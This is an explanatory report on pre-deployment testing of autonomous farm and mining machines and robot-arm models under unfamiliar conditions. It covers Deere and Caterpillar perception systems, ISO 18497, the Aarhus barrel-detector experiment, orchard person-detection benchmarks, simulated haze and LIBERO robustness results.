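# Testing AI-enabled machines before deployment, and their failures in unfamiliar conditions

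## Autonomous machines, unfamiliar conditions and the kinds of test

Autonomous machines are vehicles and tools that sense their surroundings and work with nobody at the controls. Mines use them to haul ore, and farms use them to till, plant and spray. *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant*, NSW Resources' guideline for mines in New South Wales, quotes the usual definition from the international standard ISO 17757. Under that definition, a machine in autonomous mode performs all its safety-critical functions, along with its digging or hauling, without interaction from an operator, though the operator may still give it a destination.

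Autonomous machines are in ordinary use. Caterpillar's driverless trucks had hauled more than 5 billion tonnes by June 2022, according to the company's *How Does an Autonomous Truck See?* (2022). John Deere has put a driverless kit for tillage on the market (John Deere, 2025). *Meet the First U.S. Farmer to Plant His Entire Crop Autonomously* (Morgan, 2026) describes a Kentucky grower whose small tractor, fitted with a retrofit kit, plants 2,000 acres of row crops on its own.

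Makers test such machines before selling them, but fields and mines contain conditions that nobody included in the tests. The problem is worst for machine learning, software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, measures how far the technology falls short of safety requirements. The best image classifier it cites labels 97 percent of a standard set of photographs correctly, while engineers commonly expect a safety-critical system to err about once in a billion. The two error rates differ by a factor of about 30 million, though the comparison is rough because one counts photographs and the other describes a whole system. The report covers the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, but in March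 2026 the New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, still judged that the difficulty of integrating machine learning into safety-critical work sharply limits its usefulness.

### From sensor to motion

John Deere's engineers described its 2022 8R tractor in some detail to a trade magazine, in Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022). The farmer brings the tractor to the field and plans its path. Two satellite receivers determine its position, and an automatic steering system, of a kind Deere had sold for 20 years, keeps it on that path. Locating and steering the tractor this way requires no machine learning.

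The tractor detects obstacles using six pairs of cameras that cover the full circle around it. Software compares the two views in each pair to work out distance. Three times a second, the colour and distance data go into a neural network, a learned program with 10 million adjustable numbers. The network takes four values for each pixel, three for colour and one for distance, and gives the pixel one of five labels: ground, sky, tree, large object, or "implement", which is the plough behind the tractor.

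A fixed rule then stops the tractor if an unknown object lies within about 10 metres. According to Miller (2023), in *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech*, the video processor sends a stop request and the tractor's own controls carry it out. Several people then review the images remotely and independently. If all of them call it a false alarm, they restart the tractor, and the whole process takes about 23 seconds. Otherwise the farmer gets a message and decides whether to steer around the object or come and move it.

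At 10 kilometres an hour, a tractor covers nearly a metre between one frame and the next, before any braking starts, so the distance at which it can detect things limits how fast it can safely go. Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines* (2025) reports that Deere's second generation extended that distance from 16 to 24 metres, which let the machines drive 40 percent faster.

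A haul truck has the same chain, but with different parts. Caterpillar's trucks carry a lidar, which fires over a million laser pulses a second and maps the points where they hit something solid. Machine learning helps to separate dust from obstacles in that map. Much of the rest consists of rules, including speed limits, queuing and preset priorities at intersections, according to Caterpillar's product page *Cat Command for Hauling*. Other equipment at the mine helps the trucks avoid vehicles and people. Every dozer and pick-up on the site broadcasts its position by radio, the trade magazine International Mining reported after visiting the company's proving ground, and each person who enters the trucks' zone carries a device that halts every autonomous machine in the area. Road cars don't have these aids and rely more on machine learning. The typical design in the National Academies report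 has eight separate vision components, and engineers may also use learned software for location, route planning and control.

### Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution input is sensor data or a situation unlike the data on which a system was trained and tested. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) describe this in terms of probability in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*. Developers often assume that training, testing and operational data all come from one distribution P(x, y), where x is the sensor data and y is the correct label. In a covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. For example, a person at dusk is still a person, but the pixels differ from those of a person at noon, and the network may have had few examples of people at dusk. In other cases, the system encounters something that fits none of the developers'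 labels.

Deere's engineers had not thought to include insects in the training data, and at night, with the lamps on, a moth could stop a 40,000-pound tractor. The moth was a new kind of object for the system, while dust changes the signal from a road the truck has driven before. When Caterpillar first bought its lidar, the trucks stopped nearly 200 times a day for dust. Sun and shadow cause similar problems for cameras, and a Deere engineer told Vision Systems Design that the tractor performs better in the dark, where its own lamps give constant light.

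A changed physical response is harder to notice, because the perception system may make no mistake. If a water truck has over-wetted a haul road, the lidar can find the road and the obstacle correctly while the tyres have less grip than the control software was designed for. On level ground the braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g is gravitational acceleration. At 40 kilometres an hour, this distance is about 10 metres if μ is 0.6 and about 21 metres if μ is 0.3. Caterpillar's customers mark "traction zones" on ramps, where trucks must slow down and keep further apart, but this depends on somebody knowing that the ramp is slippery.

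Last, a familiar event can occur at an unfamiliar scale. Deere's staff knew that fields have birds, but one of the company's vice-presidents told Miller that they had not expected so many, or expected the birds to stay put while the tractor waited. Scale can also overload whatever supports the machine. Reviewers who clear a stop in 23 seconds can easily serve a few tractors, but they might not cope if a dust storm stopped every tractor in a county at once.

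All of these accounts come from manufacturers, and nearly all end in an unnecessary stop, which wastes time. People get injured when a machine fails to detect an obstacle, and preventing unnecessary stops can make that failure more likely. Deere solved the bird problem by creating a class called "floaters", for which the tractor does not stop. Caterpillar's trucks no longer slow down for dust. Each exemption removes false alarms, but the machine could also mistake a real obstacle for something it has been set to ignore. Caterpillar reports that its trucks hauled their 5 billion tonnes without a lost-time injury, but this is evidence about whole mines, with their radios, stop devices and trained staff, and is much weaker evidence about the lidar.

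Some failures in unfamiliar conditions do not come from the AI. A dead radio network or a wrong map can stop or misdirect a truck even when its detector works perfectly. More training images will not prevent these failures.

### Why a detector can be confident and wrong

To compute a detector's "confidence", a typical classifier gives each class it knows a score z, then converts the scores into shares that add up to one: p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j). If a billboard has blown down into a field, a network with five classes might score it 6 for "ground" and 1 for each of the others. The formula then gives "ground" a share of 97 percent. That share measures only how far "ground" outscored the other known classes, and the formula has no option for "none of these".

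In BigDATAwire's *Nothing Runs Like a GPU-Powered, Fully Autonomous Deere* (2022), Deere gives a billboard as an example of an object with too little training data. To handle such objects, the tractor stops for anything it cannot identify. This rule is sensible, but it protects nobody if the network classifies the billboard as ground.

Engineers try to train networks to notice novelty, and software that flags unfamiliar inputs is now a research field of its own. The National Academies committee cautions, however, that a network learns only the features its training task requires. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. If a new object differs from known ones only in a respect that never varied in the training data, the network has no feature that registers the difference and treats the object as familiar. More varied data makes this less likely but does not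 rule it out. Estimates of how well a novelty detector works also assume that the novelties engineers tested resemble those the machine will later meet, and the committee finds that nobody can check that assumption before deployment.

### The ladder of tests

Makers test in stages that run roughly from cheap and artificial to expensive and real. In the cheapest stage, engineers run the detector over recorded images with known answers and count the errors. They can repeat this for every new version of the software, over millions of images, at no risk to anyone. But the recording stays the same whatever the software decides, even if it would have braked. The test images also tend to come from the same places and seasons as the training images, so a high score may reflect how well the detector works in familiar conditions.

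Simulation lets the software act and then shows the consequences, including collisions that no one would stage. It suits cases that testers cannot run on the real machine. *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems* (Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues, 2024) describes these as too dangerous, too hard to arrange or too costly for so unlikely an event. The paper's own proposal is to test a similar but harmless machine, such as a robot vacuum cleaner in place of a driverless car, provided testers can show that the two are similar enough. A simulator's dust and friction are only as accurate as the equations behind them, and the simulator will not include an event that nobody imagined. Recorded data and simulation together make up digital evaluation.

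On a test site the machine has its real weight, brakes and sensors. Caterpillar's site near Tucson has haul roads, ramps and dumping areas. The company tests new software there only after simulation and trials on smaller vehicles such as SUVs. Engineers first check the new functions, then repeat the core safety tests, with a driver in the cab who can take over. After that the truck runs for days with the cab empty. International Mining reports about two software releases a year, so each result applies only to one version. The results are also specific to conditions in Arizona. When Caterpillar took its trucks to the Canadian oil sands, it had to develop a way to recognise ruts in soft, snowy roads so that the software would not treat them as obstacles.

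A supervised trial at a working mine or farm exposes the machine to local weather, traffic and habits. But if the supervisor hits the brake, nobody learns whether the machine would have stopped by itself. Serious accidents are also rare enough that a trial may contain none even if the machine is unsafe.

The last kind of test is monitored use, which begins after pre-deployment testing has ended. Situations that no one planned for appear only at this stage, and the National Academies committee regards a permanent cycle of detecting novelties, collecting data and retraining as a requirement for machines in open surroundings. The drawback is that bystanders are present while the learning goes on. Monitoring can also miss failures. Deere collects data whenever a tractor stops, which catches false alarms well, but an object that the detector missed causes no stop. To find such misses, Deere depends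 on a background program that searches for unusual images.

The National Academies report distinguishes reliability (working under expected conditions) from robustness (working under slightly abnormal ones) and resilience (coping with the unexpected). Machines need resilience to handle out-of-distribution inputs, but the report finds that researchers have concentrated on the reliability of single components and done little work on resilience.

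### Operating domain, safe state and functional safety

Engineers limit the problem by stating where a machine may work. Its operating domain is the set of conditions (place, weather, light, speed, people present) they designed it for, and their safety claims apply only within that domain. A machine can still meet unfamiliar inputs there. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside its domain, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the network may fail on the European sign too because the training images hardly include it. The machine must also recognise when it has left its domain, and if it relies on a camera to detect fog, an error in detecting fog can make it misjudge whether it is still inside.

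A machine that cannot continue safely needs a safe state to fall back to, usually a stop. Stopping works well in fields because, as a Deere executive pointed out in 2022, there is no driver behind the tractor to run into it. Elsewhere, stopping can cause problems. For example, a haul truck that stops in soft, snowy ruts may get stuck.

Functional safety is the discipline that sets limits on how often a safety function, such as stopping for a person, may fail dangerously, and checks that those limits are met. Its practitioners list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, set requirements to match, test against them, and keep monitoring in service. They do not expect any single part to be perfect. If two detectors each miss 3 percent of obstacles and their failures are independent, both miss together in 0.09 percent of cases, and six such detectors would all miss together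 in fewer than one in a billion. Unfamiliar conditions can undermine this calculation because they can make detectors fail together. Thick dust, for example, can defeat a camera and a lidar at the same time.

### Law, code, standard and guidance

The kind of rule determines who can make a company do this testing. The simplest way to tell the kinds apart is by the consequences of ignoring them. A company that ignores a law commits an offence or cannot legally sell the product, and a regulator can prosecute it or stop the work.

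An approved code of practice is less binding. The main example in mining is WorkSafe Western Australia's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2025). A mine may depart from it by using another method that is at least as safe, according to the text reproduced by NRSPP, an Australian road-safety partnership. But an inspector may cite the code when ordering a mine to improve or to stop, and a court may treat it as evidence of what the mine should have done. In practice, a mine that ignores the code has to show that its own method is as good. The title "code of practice" does not by itself show that a document has this legal standing. Growers and tractor makers drew up Grain Producers Australia's *Code of Practice* (2021) for driverless farm machinery themselves, with the mining code as an acknowledged source.

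Committees of experts write technical standards such as ISO 17757, and ignoring one carries no penalty unless a law, code or contract refers to it. A mine that ignores voluntary guidance, such as the New South Wales guideline, breaks no rule by doing so, but it still has a general duty to keep workers safe.

The National Academies committee does not think guidance is enough for safety-critical systems. It argues in its chapter on regulation that society should expect manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before broad use, instead of relying on investigations after accidents. It also holds that some of the assumptions behind such a safety case cannot be checked until the machine is in use. Whether the law should require testing before deployment therefore depends partly on whether that testing can find the failures that unfamiliar conditions cause.

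## Two experiments on detecting people in fields and orchards

A test of whether a tractor stops for people should preferably use an object in place of a person. The draft of ISO 18497, the international safety standard for driverless and partly automated farm machinery, specified a barrel-shaped object with roughly the outline of a head and torso to represent a seated person. A machine had to detect this object robustly to comply with the draft.

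In *Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines*, Steen, Christiansen and colleagues (2016) asked whether a camera system could do that and still be dangerous. As part of a project on safer autonomous farm equipment at Aarhus University in Denmark, they deliberately trained a neural network to detect only the barrel.

### Training a network on the barrel alone

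To build a small training set, the researchers filmed the barrel in five short clips with an iPhone 6, turning it and varying the distance and light. They took 437 frames from the clips and cut out 1,925 small patches that contained the barrel. Another 11,550 patches without the barrel came from the same frames and from a public database of face photographs, with the faces left out.

They started from AlexNet, a well-known network that already sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, and replaced its last layer with one that had two outputs, barrel and no barrel. Retraining took an hour or two on a single graphics card. To search a whole picture, the software slides a window across it and scores each position for the likelihood of a barrel. It repeats the search at 13 image scales so the same network can find both small, distant barrels and ones that nearly fill the frame.

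For the trial, the team used separate recordings, made while driving towards stationary obstacles in row crops and in grass. The obstacles included the barrel, people, animals and well covers. In the row crops, the machine approached the barrel 14 times, and the network detected it every time, first at a distance of 10 to 20 metres (14.6 on average). During mowing, tall grass hid much of the barrel, so the network detected it only from about 6 metres, though it did so on all eight approaches. It did not detect the people, whether adults or children.

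This detector is not ready for sale, and Steen and colleagues call their results preliminary because they had no recordings in varied weather and the software did not run in real time. But the experiment was about the test, and one detector that finds the barrel and misses people is enough to show that passing the test does not guarantee detecting people.

### What the scores count

People usually quote the network's precision, which was 99.9 percent in row crops and 90.8 percent in grass. Precision is the share of detections that are correct. In row crops the network marked a barrel 2,852 times and was wrong once. In grass it was wrong 31 times out of 338, mostly because it mistook part of the tractor, visible in the picture, for a barrel.

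Precision leaves out everything the network failed to mark. The hit rate, TP/(TP + FN), includes the misses (FN), and it was much lower, at 36.7 percent in row crops and 28.1 percent in grass. Most of those misses were barrels still too far away, and between 4 and 7 metres the network found the barrel in about 97 percent of row-crop frames. (The published counts do not quite tally. The paper lists 936 labelled barrels in the grass recordings, while its hits and misses add up to 1,094. The discrepancy has no bearing on the people.)

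Both scores measure only whether the network finds the barrel, so neither counts a missed person as an error. If a child stands in front of the mower and the network marks nothing, the machine would keep driving, but the frame counts as a true negative, or correct answer, because a child is not a barrel. In the earlier billboard example, by contrast, the network was wrong when it called the billboard "ground".

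The draft required a success rate of 99.99 percent in various weather conditions, but Steen and colleagues found it unclear how to measure that. Their network scored 100 percent when counted by approach and 36.7 percent when counted by frame. Counting approaches makes more sense for safety, since a tractor needs to detect an obstacle only once, in time to stop, but there were only 14 approaches. A detector that missed the barrel on 19 percent of approaches would still have a 5 percent chance of detecting it 14 times in a row (0.81¹⁴ ≈ 0.05). Demonstrating a 99.99 percent success rate with the usual 95 percent confidence would take about 30,000 approaches without a miss.

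No test site will run 30,000 approaches for every software release, which is one reason engineers use recorded images. The 14,153 row-crop frames came from only seven recordings, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they cannot replace thousands of separate encounters.

A machine can also detect the barrel on every approach and still fail to stop in time. Suppose a mower travels at 20 kilometres an hour on wet grass with a friction coefficient of 0.3. By the braking formula given earlier, it needs about 5.3 metres to stop, and it covers another 1.9 metres if the software takes a third of a second to process an image. The total is more than 7 metres, so a mower that first detects the barrel at 6 metres will hit it. At 10 kilometres an hour, it would stop well before reaching the barrel. The draft did make the required distance depend on working speed and machine type, so a pass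 is valid only for a particular speed.

### Why the barrel suited older sensors

A test that uses a stand-in, such as a barrel for a seated person, relies on the usually unstated assumption that the detector responds only to features the two share, such as height and width. If that is true, a machine that detects the barrel will also detect a seated person.

The third step is almost certain to hold for an ultrasonic sensor or a simple lidar because of how these sensors work. The sensor sends out sound or light and measures how long the echo takes to return. The machine stops if an echo comes back from an object of a certain size within a certain distance, whether the object is a barrel, a farmer or a calf. Steen and colleagues accept the barrel as a sensible test for these sensors.

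The third step fails for a network that processes camera images. Training adjusts the network until it separates barrels from everything else in the training set, and it can use any visible difference to do so. The network might rely on the barrel's colour, smooth surface or straight sides, none of which a person shares. The engineer does not choose these features and may not know what they are. More trials with the barrel, even 30,000 of them, would support only the first step of the argument, that the machine detects the barrel.

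A real manufacturer would no doubt train on pictures of people, but the same problem can arise without any intent to cheat. A company that has to pass a test with a known object will probably photograph that object, add the pictures to its training data and adjust the software until it passes. The detector then becomes better at detecting barrels than at detecting people. The test overstates how well the machine protects people, and nobody can tell from the result by how much.

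Deere's rule of stopping for anything the tractor cannot identify helps here, because it makes a camera system somewhat more like one that stops for any object it detects. But a two-output network like the Danish one classes grass, sky and people all as "no barrel", so it has no "unidentified" output to trigger the rule.

The older sensors have limits too. Someone lying down is lower than the barrel, and a flat scanning beam set at the height of a seated person can pass over them. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2017) points out that in orchards, lidar alone cannot distinguish people from some plants that a tractor should drive over. A machine that stopped for every echo would hardly move between the trees, so its maker has to add software that decides which echoes matter. If that software learns from examples, the barrel is no longer a safe stand-in for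 a person in tests of lidar either.

Steen and colleagues proposed a more lifelike test object, a mannequin that testers could stand up, sit down or lay on the ground. It should keep the colour, material and warmth of the existing barrel, which is warmed with hot water. They also suggested adding animals, but cautioned that even then a detector would not be guaranteed to find real obstacles in the field. A network can learn a particular mannequin as easily as it learned the barrel, so a mannequin helps most if the manufacturer does not know beforehand which one the tester will use or what its clothes and posture will be.

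### The 2024 edition of ISO 18497

The finished standard appeared in 2018, and ISO replaced it in July 2024 with a four-part edition, *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024). Part 1 covers machine design and vocabulary, Part 2 obstacle protection, Part 3 the zones in which machines work alone, and Part 4 verification and validation.

Part 2 covers obstacle detection much more broadly than a test with one barrel. It requires designers to prevent missed detections, late detections, misclassifications and errors in an object's position. It lists typical causes, including 18 for missed or late detection alone. Crops, dust, fog, snow or rain may hide a person. Direct sun, shadow or darkness may make the sensor data unreliable. Rough ground may tilt a laser beam into the soil or the sky. A person's clothes may match the background, and on a hot day a thermal camera may show no contrast between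 a body and the field. Dust may also settle on the sensor.

ISO's list of causes of misclassification includes a model that cannot interpret real conditions well enough because of how it was trained or validated, so the standard itself now contains something close to the Danish objection. A manufacturer that trained a network on the barrel alone would violate Part 2, regardless of the test results.

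Read literally, though, Part 2 requires something impossible, as ISO acknowledges: "There is no sensing technology that works perfectly in all conditions". In practice, the designer has to decide how much prevention is enough. Part 2 has an annex on detection performance, but ISO labels it "informative", which means designers can comply with the standard without following it. The principles apply only where a risk assessment finds a significant hazard, and they do not cover machines built before Part 2 was published, such as Deere's 2022 tractor.

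Part 3 sets principles for systems that stop a machine from crossing the boundary of its zone, though ISO's definition of the scope excludes the zone itself. These systems protect people outside the boundary but not someone who walks in, which is easy to do on a farm. Pezzementi and colleagues observe that even heavily automated farms usually still have workers on site and loose security perimeters. At a mine, everyone in a haul truck's zone carries a stop device, so the truck's lidar is only one of several layers of protection. A tractor in an orchard relies much more on its perception system.

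A replacement for the barrel test would belong in Part 4, which lists five ways to verify a design (inspection, measurement, testing, simulation and analysis) and requires at least two of them for obstacle detection. Tests must cover abnormal as well as normal conditions. Validation then includes judging whether the tests, conditions and procedures were appropriate, and whether the safety functions are as reliable as functional safety requires. But ISO sets no success rate or number of trials in these clauses, and names no independent body to make the judgement. Test objects, weather influences and about 25 pages of sample procedures are in informative annexes.

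The standard obstacle in the 2024 edition is still meant to represent a seated human body, according to *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* (Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2025), a review of test methods from the University of Bologna. Japan's national agricultural research organisation, NARO, uses this obstacle in its test for driverless tractors. Testers place three in front of the tractor and three behind it, and the tractor has to detect them, warn anyone nearby and stop without touching them. The test doesn't distinguish between detecting obstacles and detecting people. If a tractor passes it with cameras and a learned detector, the Danish objection applies in full.

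The new edition addresses the objection in principle but leaves most decisions about testing to the manufacturer. It provides a good list of things to test, though a less diligent company could choose easy tests, judge them appropriate and claim compliance. ISO expects standards for particular types of machine to follow, and these could fix the test objects and the pass marks. Until they do, a buyer who is told that a tractor "meets ISO 18497" will know little about how well it detects people without seeing the test records.

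### People among the trees

The second line of work started with video of real people, which Pezzementi and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center in Pittsburgh collected in apple and orange orchards between 2013 and 2015. They chose orchards partly because so many people work there; by their figures, orchards account for 23 percent of hired farm labour in the United States. They also cite an older survey in which tractors were the leading cause of death in farming and nearly a quarter of the tractor deaths were run-overs.

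The team mounted a pair of cameras on the roof of a tractor and of a pickup truck and recorded 7.5 pairs of images a second, along with the vehicle's position. The published benchmark contains 76,000 labelled images of people and 19,000 without people. The team described it as, to their knowledge, the first public benchmark for detecting people in any off-road setting.

Orchards make people easier to detect in some ways and harder in others. The background is mostly green and brown, so people's clothes often stand out better than in a street. But pedestrians in street pictures mostly stand or walk, while orchard workers crouch, bend and climb ladders, with branches covering their sides and weeds covering their legs. The researchers asked their subjects to act out such poses, including falling into view and lying on the ground. Occlusion matters more than on a road because an orchard tractor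 routinely has to push through branches, and there may be somebody behind them.

The team used the benchmark to test its own network and three detectors that had done well on pictures of city streets. The change from street to orchard images is a covariate shift, and the urban detectors' strong performance did not carry over directly. The team's network, which also used the area surrounding each candidate, did substantially better, especially on people who appeared small in the image. Further training on orchard images also improved results significantly.

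The comparison is fairer to people than the barrel test, but it also has gaps. Each group of recordings shows one person in one outfit performing set poses, so there are far fewer different people than images. The team also left out seasonal change and wind, both of which it considered important for machines in long service. Bare branches alter the colours and hiding places in an orchard, and wind moves the whole background.

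### A little haze and many false alarms

The group used these recordings to test robustness in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2018). They altered the images by computer and ran several leading person detectors on the results. They already knew where the person was in each picture, so they needed no new labelling or field trips. They could make the same picture gradually worse and record when the detector lost the person. Nothing else in the picture changed, so any change in the output came from the manipulation. In a recording made on a dusty day, the light, the people and the place will usually have changed too, so a change in the output can't be attributed to the dust alone.

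Some of the manipulations, such as a plain blur, use only the image. Two others, haze and defocus, also use distance, which the team calculated from the paired cameras. Distance matters because real haze hides a distant tree more than a near one, and an out-of-focus lens blurs objects differently depending on how far away they are.

The usual equation for haze gives the observed colour of a point as I = J·t + A(1 − t), where J is the point's colour in clear air, A is the colour of the haze, and t is the share of the point's light that gets through. That share falls with distance as t = e^(−βd), where d is the distance and β describes how thick the haze is. With β at 0.05 per metre, 78 percent of the light from a person gets through at 5 metres and 37 percent at 20 metres, and light from the haze makes up the rest of what reaches the camera.

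Pezzementi and colleagues report that performance sometimes dropped catastrophically after changes people could barely see. In a 2018 post also titled *Putting image manipulations in context*, co-author Philip Koopman quantifies the worst cases for MS-CNN, a detector with a strong record on city streets. Under moderate blur or haze, continuing to detect the person meant accepting a false-alarm rate 1,000 to 100,000 times as high.

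A detector gives each possible person in an image a score between 0 and 1, and an engineer sets the threshold above which the machine reacts. A lower threshold detects more people but also mistakes more objects, such as tree trunks, for people. If a tractor processes three images a second, as Deere's does, a threshold that produces one false alarm in 10,000 images will produce roughly one an hour. If haze reduced a person's score, the engineer would have to lower the threshold for the tractor to react to that person. If that led to 1,000 times as many false alarms, the tractor would stop about every three seconds. At 100,000 times as many, there would be ten false alarms in every image. No farmer would run a tractor like that, so the threshold would stay where it was and the tractor would not react to the person.

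The examples in the post are the pictures with the largest change for one detector, so they are good evidence of how badly such a detector can fail but not of how often. Severe failures still matter for safety, because the average result can look good even when the detector barely registers a few people.

In some cases, the team could predict a detector's performance under the distance-based manipulations from its performance under the simpler ones. In those cases, a developer with a single camera and no distance data can still learn something useful from the simpler tests with little effort.

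### How far simulated haze stands for dust

The haze equation, in its simple form, uses one value of β for the whole scene, but dust behind a cultivator comes in plumes that are thick in one place and thin a metre away. A detector may mistake the edge of a plume for an object. The dust also moves from frame to frame, and it can look bright with low sun behind it but dull when lit from the other side. Some of it settles on the lens and blocks the same part of every image until somebody cleans it off.

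The distances are also a problem, because the researchers calculated them from clear images and then added the haze. A tractor in real dust has to calculate distance from two dusty images, so its distance estimates may go wrong at the same time as its detector. Testing for that failure would require degrading both camera images first and then running the whole perception system on them.

Training on simulated haze is not a reliable fix. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), a study of distorted images concerned mainly with road driving, notes that training a network on several kinds of distortion does not make it generally robust to kinds absent from its training. Standard detectors kept as little as 30 to 60 percent of their original performance on distorted images, and they failed on objects that a person could still see clearly through added snow. Repainting the training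 images in different artistic styles did help across many types of distortion. Robustness can therefore improve without examples of every kind of bad weather, although these gains were also measured on simulated distortions.

I expect simulated haze to be much better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If a detector misses a person in thin, even, motionless haze, it is unlikely to cope with thick, uneven, moving dust, and its developer can learn this in an afternoon at a desk. But passing the test shows only that the detector can handle the kind of haze the equation describes.

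### Dummies, fog chambers and live people

Both experiments are old, and neither tested a machine that a farmer can buy today. More recent test procedures draw on one or the other of their lessons. The French research institute INRAE and French robot makers developed a set of protocols called ARPA, which Piovaccari and colleagues compare with the Japanese test. ARPA still uses the standard obstacle to test general collision avoidance, but it adds a heated dummy of a child to test how robots respond to people. Testers stand the dummy up in a field or between orchard rows, then lay it down, first in line with the robot's path and then across it. The robot has to stop before it or its implement touches the dummy. This is close to what the Aarhus team had asked for.

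Another ARPA protocol tests the robot in a chamber that produces fog and rain. Testers first run each condition without an obstacle, to check whether the fog or rain alone sets off an alarm. They then place the standard obstacle ahead of the robot, first at the edge of the zone where it should stop and then at the edge of the zone where it should give a warning. This is clearly better than testing with altered pictures, because real droplets affect lidar and cameras together and can wet the lens.

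As Piovaccari and colleagues describe the protocols, however, the child dummy and the fog are used in separate tests. The weather chamber contains the standard obstacle, so a camera system could pass both tests by recognising the obstacle in fog and a child in clear air, without showing that it can recognise a child in fog. The chamber also doesn't produce dust, low sun or darkness, all of which ISO lists as reasons for missing a person.

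In Britain, the *HRI Live Detection Test Procedure v1.2* (2025) from ARRNet, a network concerned with the regulation of farm robots, goes further by including live adults. They wear light, dark or high-visibility clothes, carry a tray or a box in some trials, and may be partly hidden. The procedure also uses dummies, including one on a wheeled platform to imitate someone crossing, and ordinary objects such as trolleys and cardboard boxes. A detector that had learned to recognise only one test object would probably fail these varied tests.

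The procedure allows the robot to remain stationary throughout, with its autonomous mode switched on. That makes it much easier to justify putting a person in front of it, but a parked robot does not vibrate, pitch over furrows or raise dust, and it has no braking distance. It is hard to combine a real person with a fully realistic approach safely. Dummies partly solve this problem, since a robot can drive at them. In ARRNet's moving trials, the obstacle enters the path five seconds before the robot arrives, or about 14 metres ahead of it at 10 kilometres an hour. A picker who steps out from between two trees may be much closer to the machine.

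The French, Japanese and British documents describe how to test, but detection rates in dust or darkness have to come from running the tests on particular machines. Piovaccari and colleagues report that these machines have no internationally recognised certification process yet. A tractor that passes in Japan has therefore met a different standard of proof for human detection from a robot that passes in France, even though both tests follow the principles of ISO 18497.

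## Robot benchmarks when the scene is changed

In the tractors and trucks described so far, a network labels what the sensors pick up, and separate software decides where to drive and when to stop. Robotics researchers are now combining these steps in a single network called a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the next movements of a robot arm. The model doesn't have to produce a list of detected objects that testers could check, so they mostly have to judge it by what the arm does. Much of this testing happens in simulation, and since 2025 several teams have measured how far the scores fall when they change the scene.

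### The LIBERO benchmark

*LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 130 simulated household tasks for studying whether a robot arm can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The arm may have to open a drawer and put a bowl in it, or pick up a bottle and drop it in a basket. For each task, people steered the simulated arm to record 50 demonstrations for a network to imitate. Other researchers adopted the tasks as a general test of skill, and they now usually report results on 40 of them, in four groups called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, with 50 trials per task.

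Software scores each trial as a success or a failure. In the drawer task, a trial succeeds once the top drawer is open and the bowl is inside it. The software does not check what else the arm does, so an arm that knocked a plate off the table could still succeed. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) therefore examines only successful runs, to test whether the arm behaves worse in ways the success rate may not show.

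The test scenes are very similar to the training scenes. In the drawer task, the bowl starts at a random point in a square 5 centimetres wide and always faces the same way. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the tests repeat the instructions, objects, surroundings and goals of the training tasks, with almost invisible differences in starting position. In the notation used earlier, P(x) hardly changes between training and test. By 2025, several models had scored above 95 percent on these tests.

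### Seven changes to the scene

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten trained models in *LIBERO-Plus*, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for three of them.

| Change | How much | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | up to twice as far away, moved 15–75° around the scene, or turned 2–10° | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
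| Arm's starting pose | joints shifted by 0.1–0.5 (probably radians, so 6–29°) | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Object layout | extra objects added, or the target moved or turned | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| Image noise | blur, fog, distortion as if through glass | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Wording | longer or more roundabout instructions | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
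| Background | new textures on walls and tables | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |

Moving the camera or starting the arm in a new pose lowered scores the most overall. Fei and colleagues call such changes modest, but that understates a camera move of 75 degrees around the table, and the averages mix severe cases with mild ones. Before publishing the final set of 10,030 scenes, they also removed scenes that all or most models could handle, though this made little difference to OpenVLA-OFT, whose camera score fell from 59.7 to 56.4 percent.

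Lighting mattered less than expected, partly because many models have a second camera on the robot arm's wrist. With the main camera blacked out, three such models still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of trials. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8 percent of trials when the main camera was moved.

The good scores for reworded instructions were misleading, because OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object tasks when the instruction was blank. When asked for butter in a scene where the training instruction had always been to pick up alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup.

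Fei and colleagues ran 2,000 trials of OpenVLA-OFT for each combination of two changes, and success rates were consistently lower than the separate effects of the changes would predict. For example, if one change leaves 80 percent of the original success rate and another leaves 50 percent, the two together should leave 40 percent if their effects are independent. Dust and low sun often occur together in a field, so a maker that varies one condition at a time will probably overestimate how well its machine performs.

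### How a memorised movement earns a high score

A robot can pick up an object without seeing it if the object is always in nearly the same place. Suppose a bottle starts at a random point in a 5-centimetre square, as the bowl does in the drawer task, and the gripper lifts the bottle whenever it closes within 3 centimetres of the bottle's centre. A blind program that always sends the gripper to the middle of the square scores about 95 percent, because only the corners, about 5 percent of the square's area, are more than 3 centimetres from the middle. If the tester shifts the square sideways by 7 centimetres, the score drops to zero because the bottle is always at least 4.5 centimetres from where the gripper closes.

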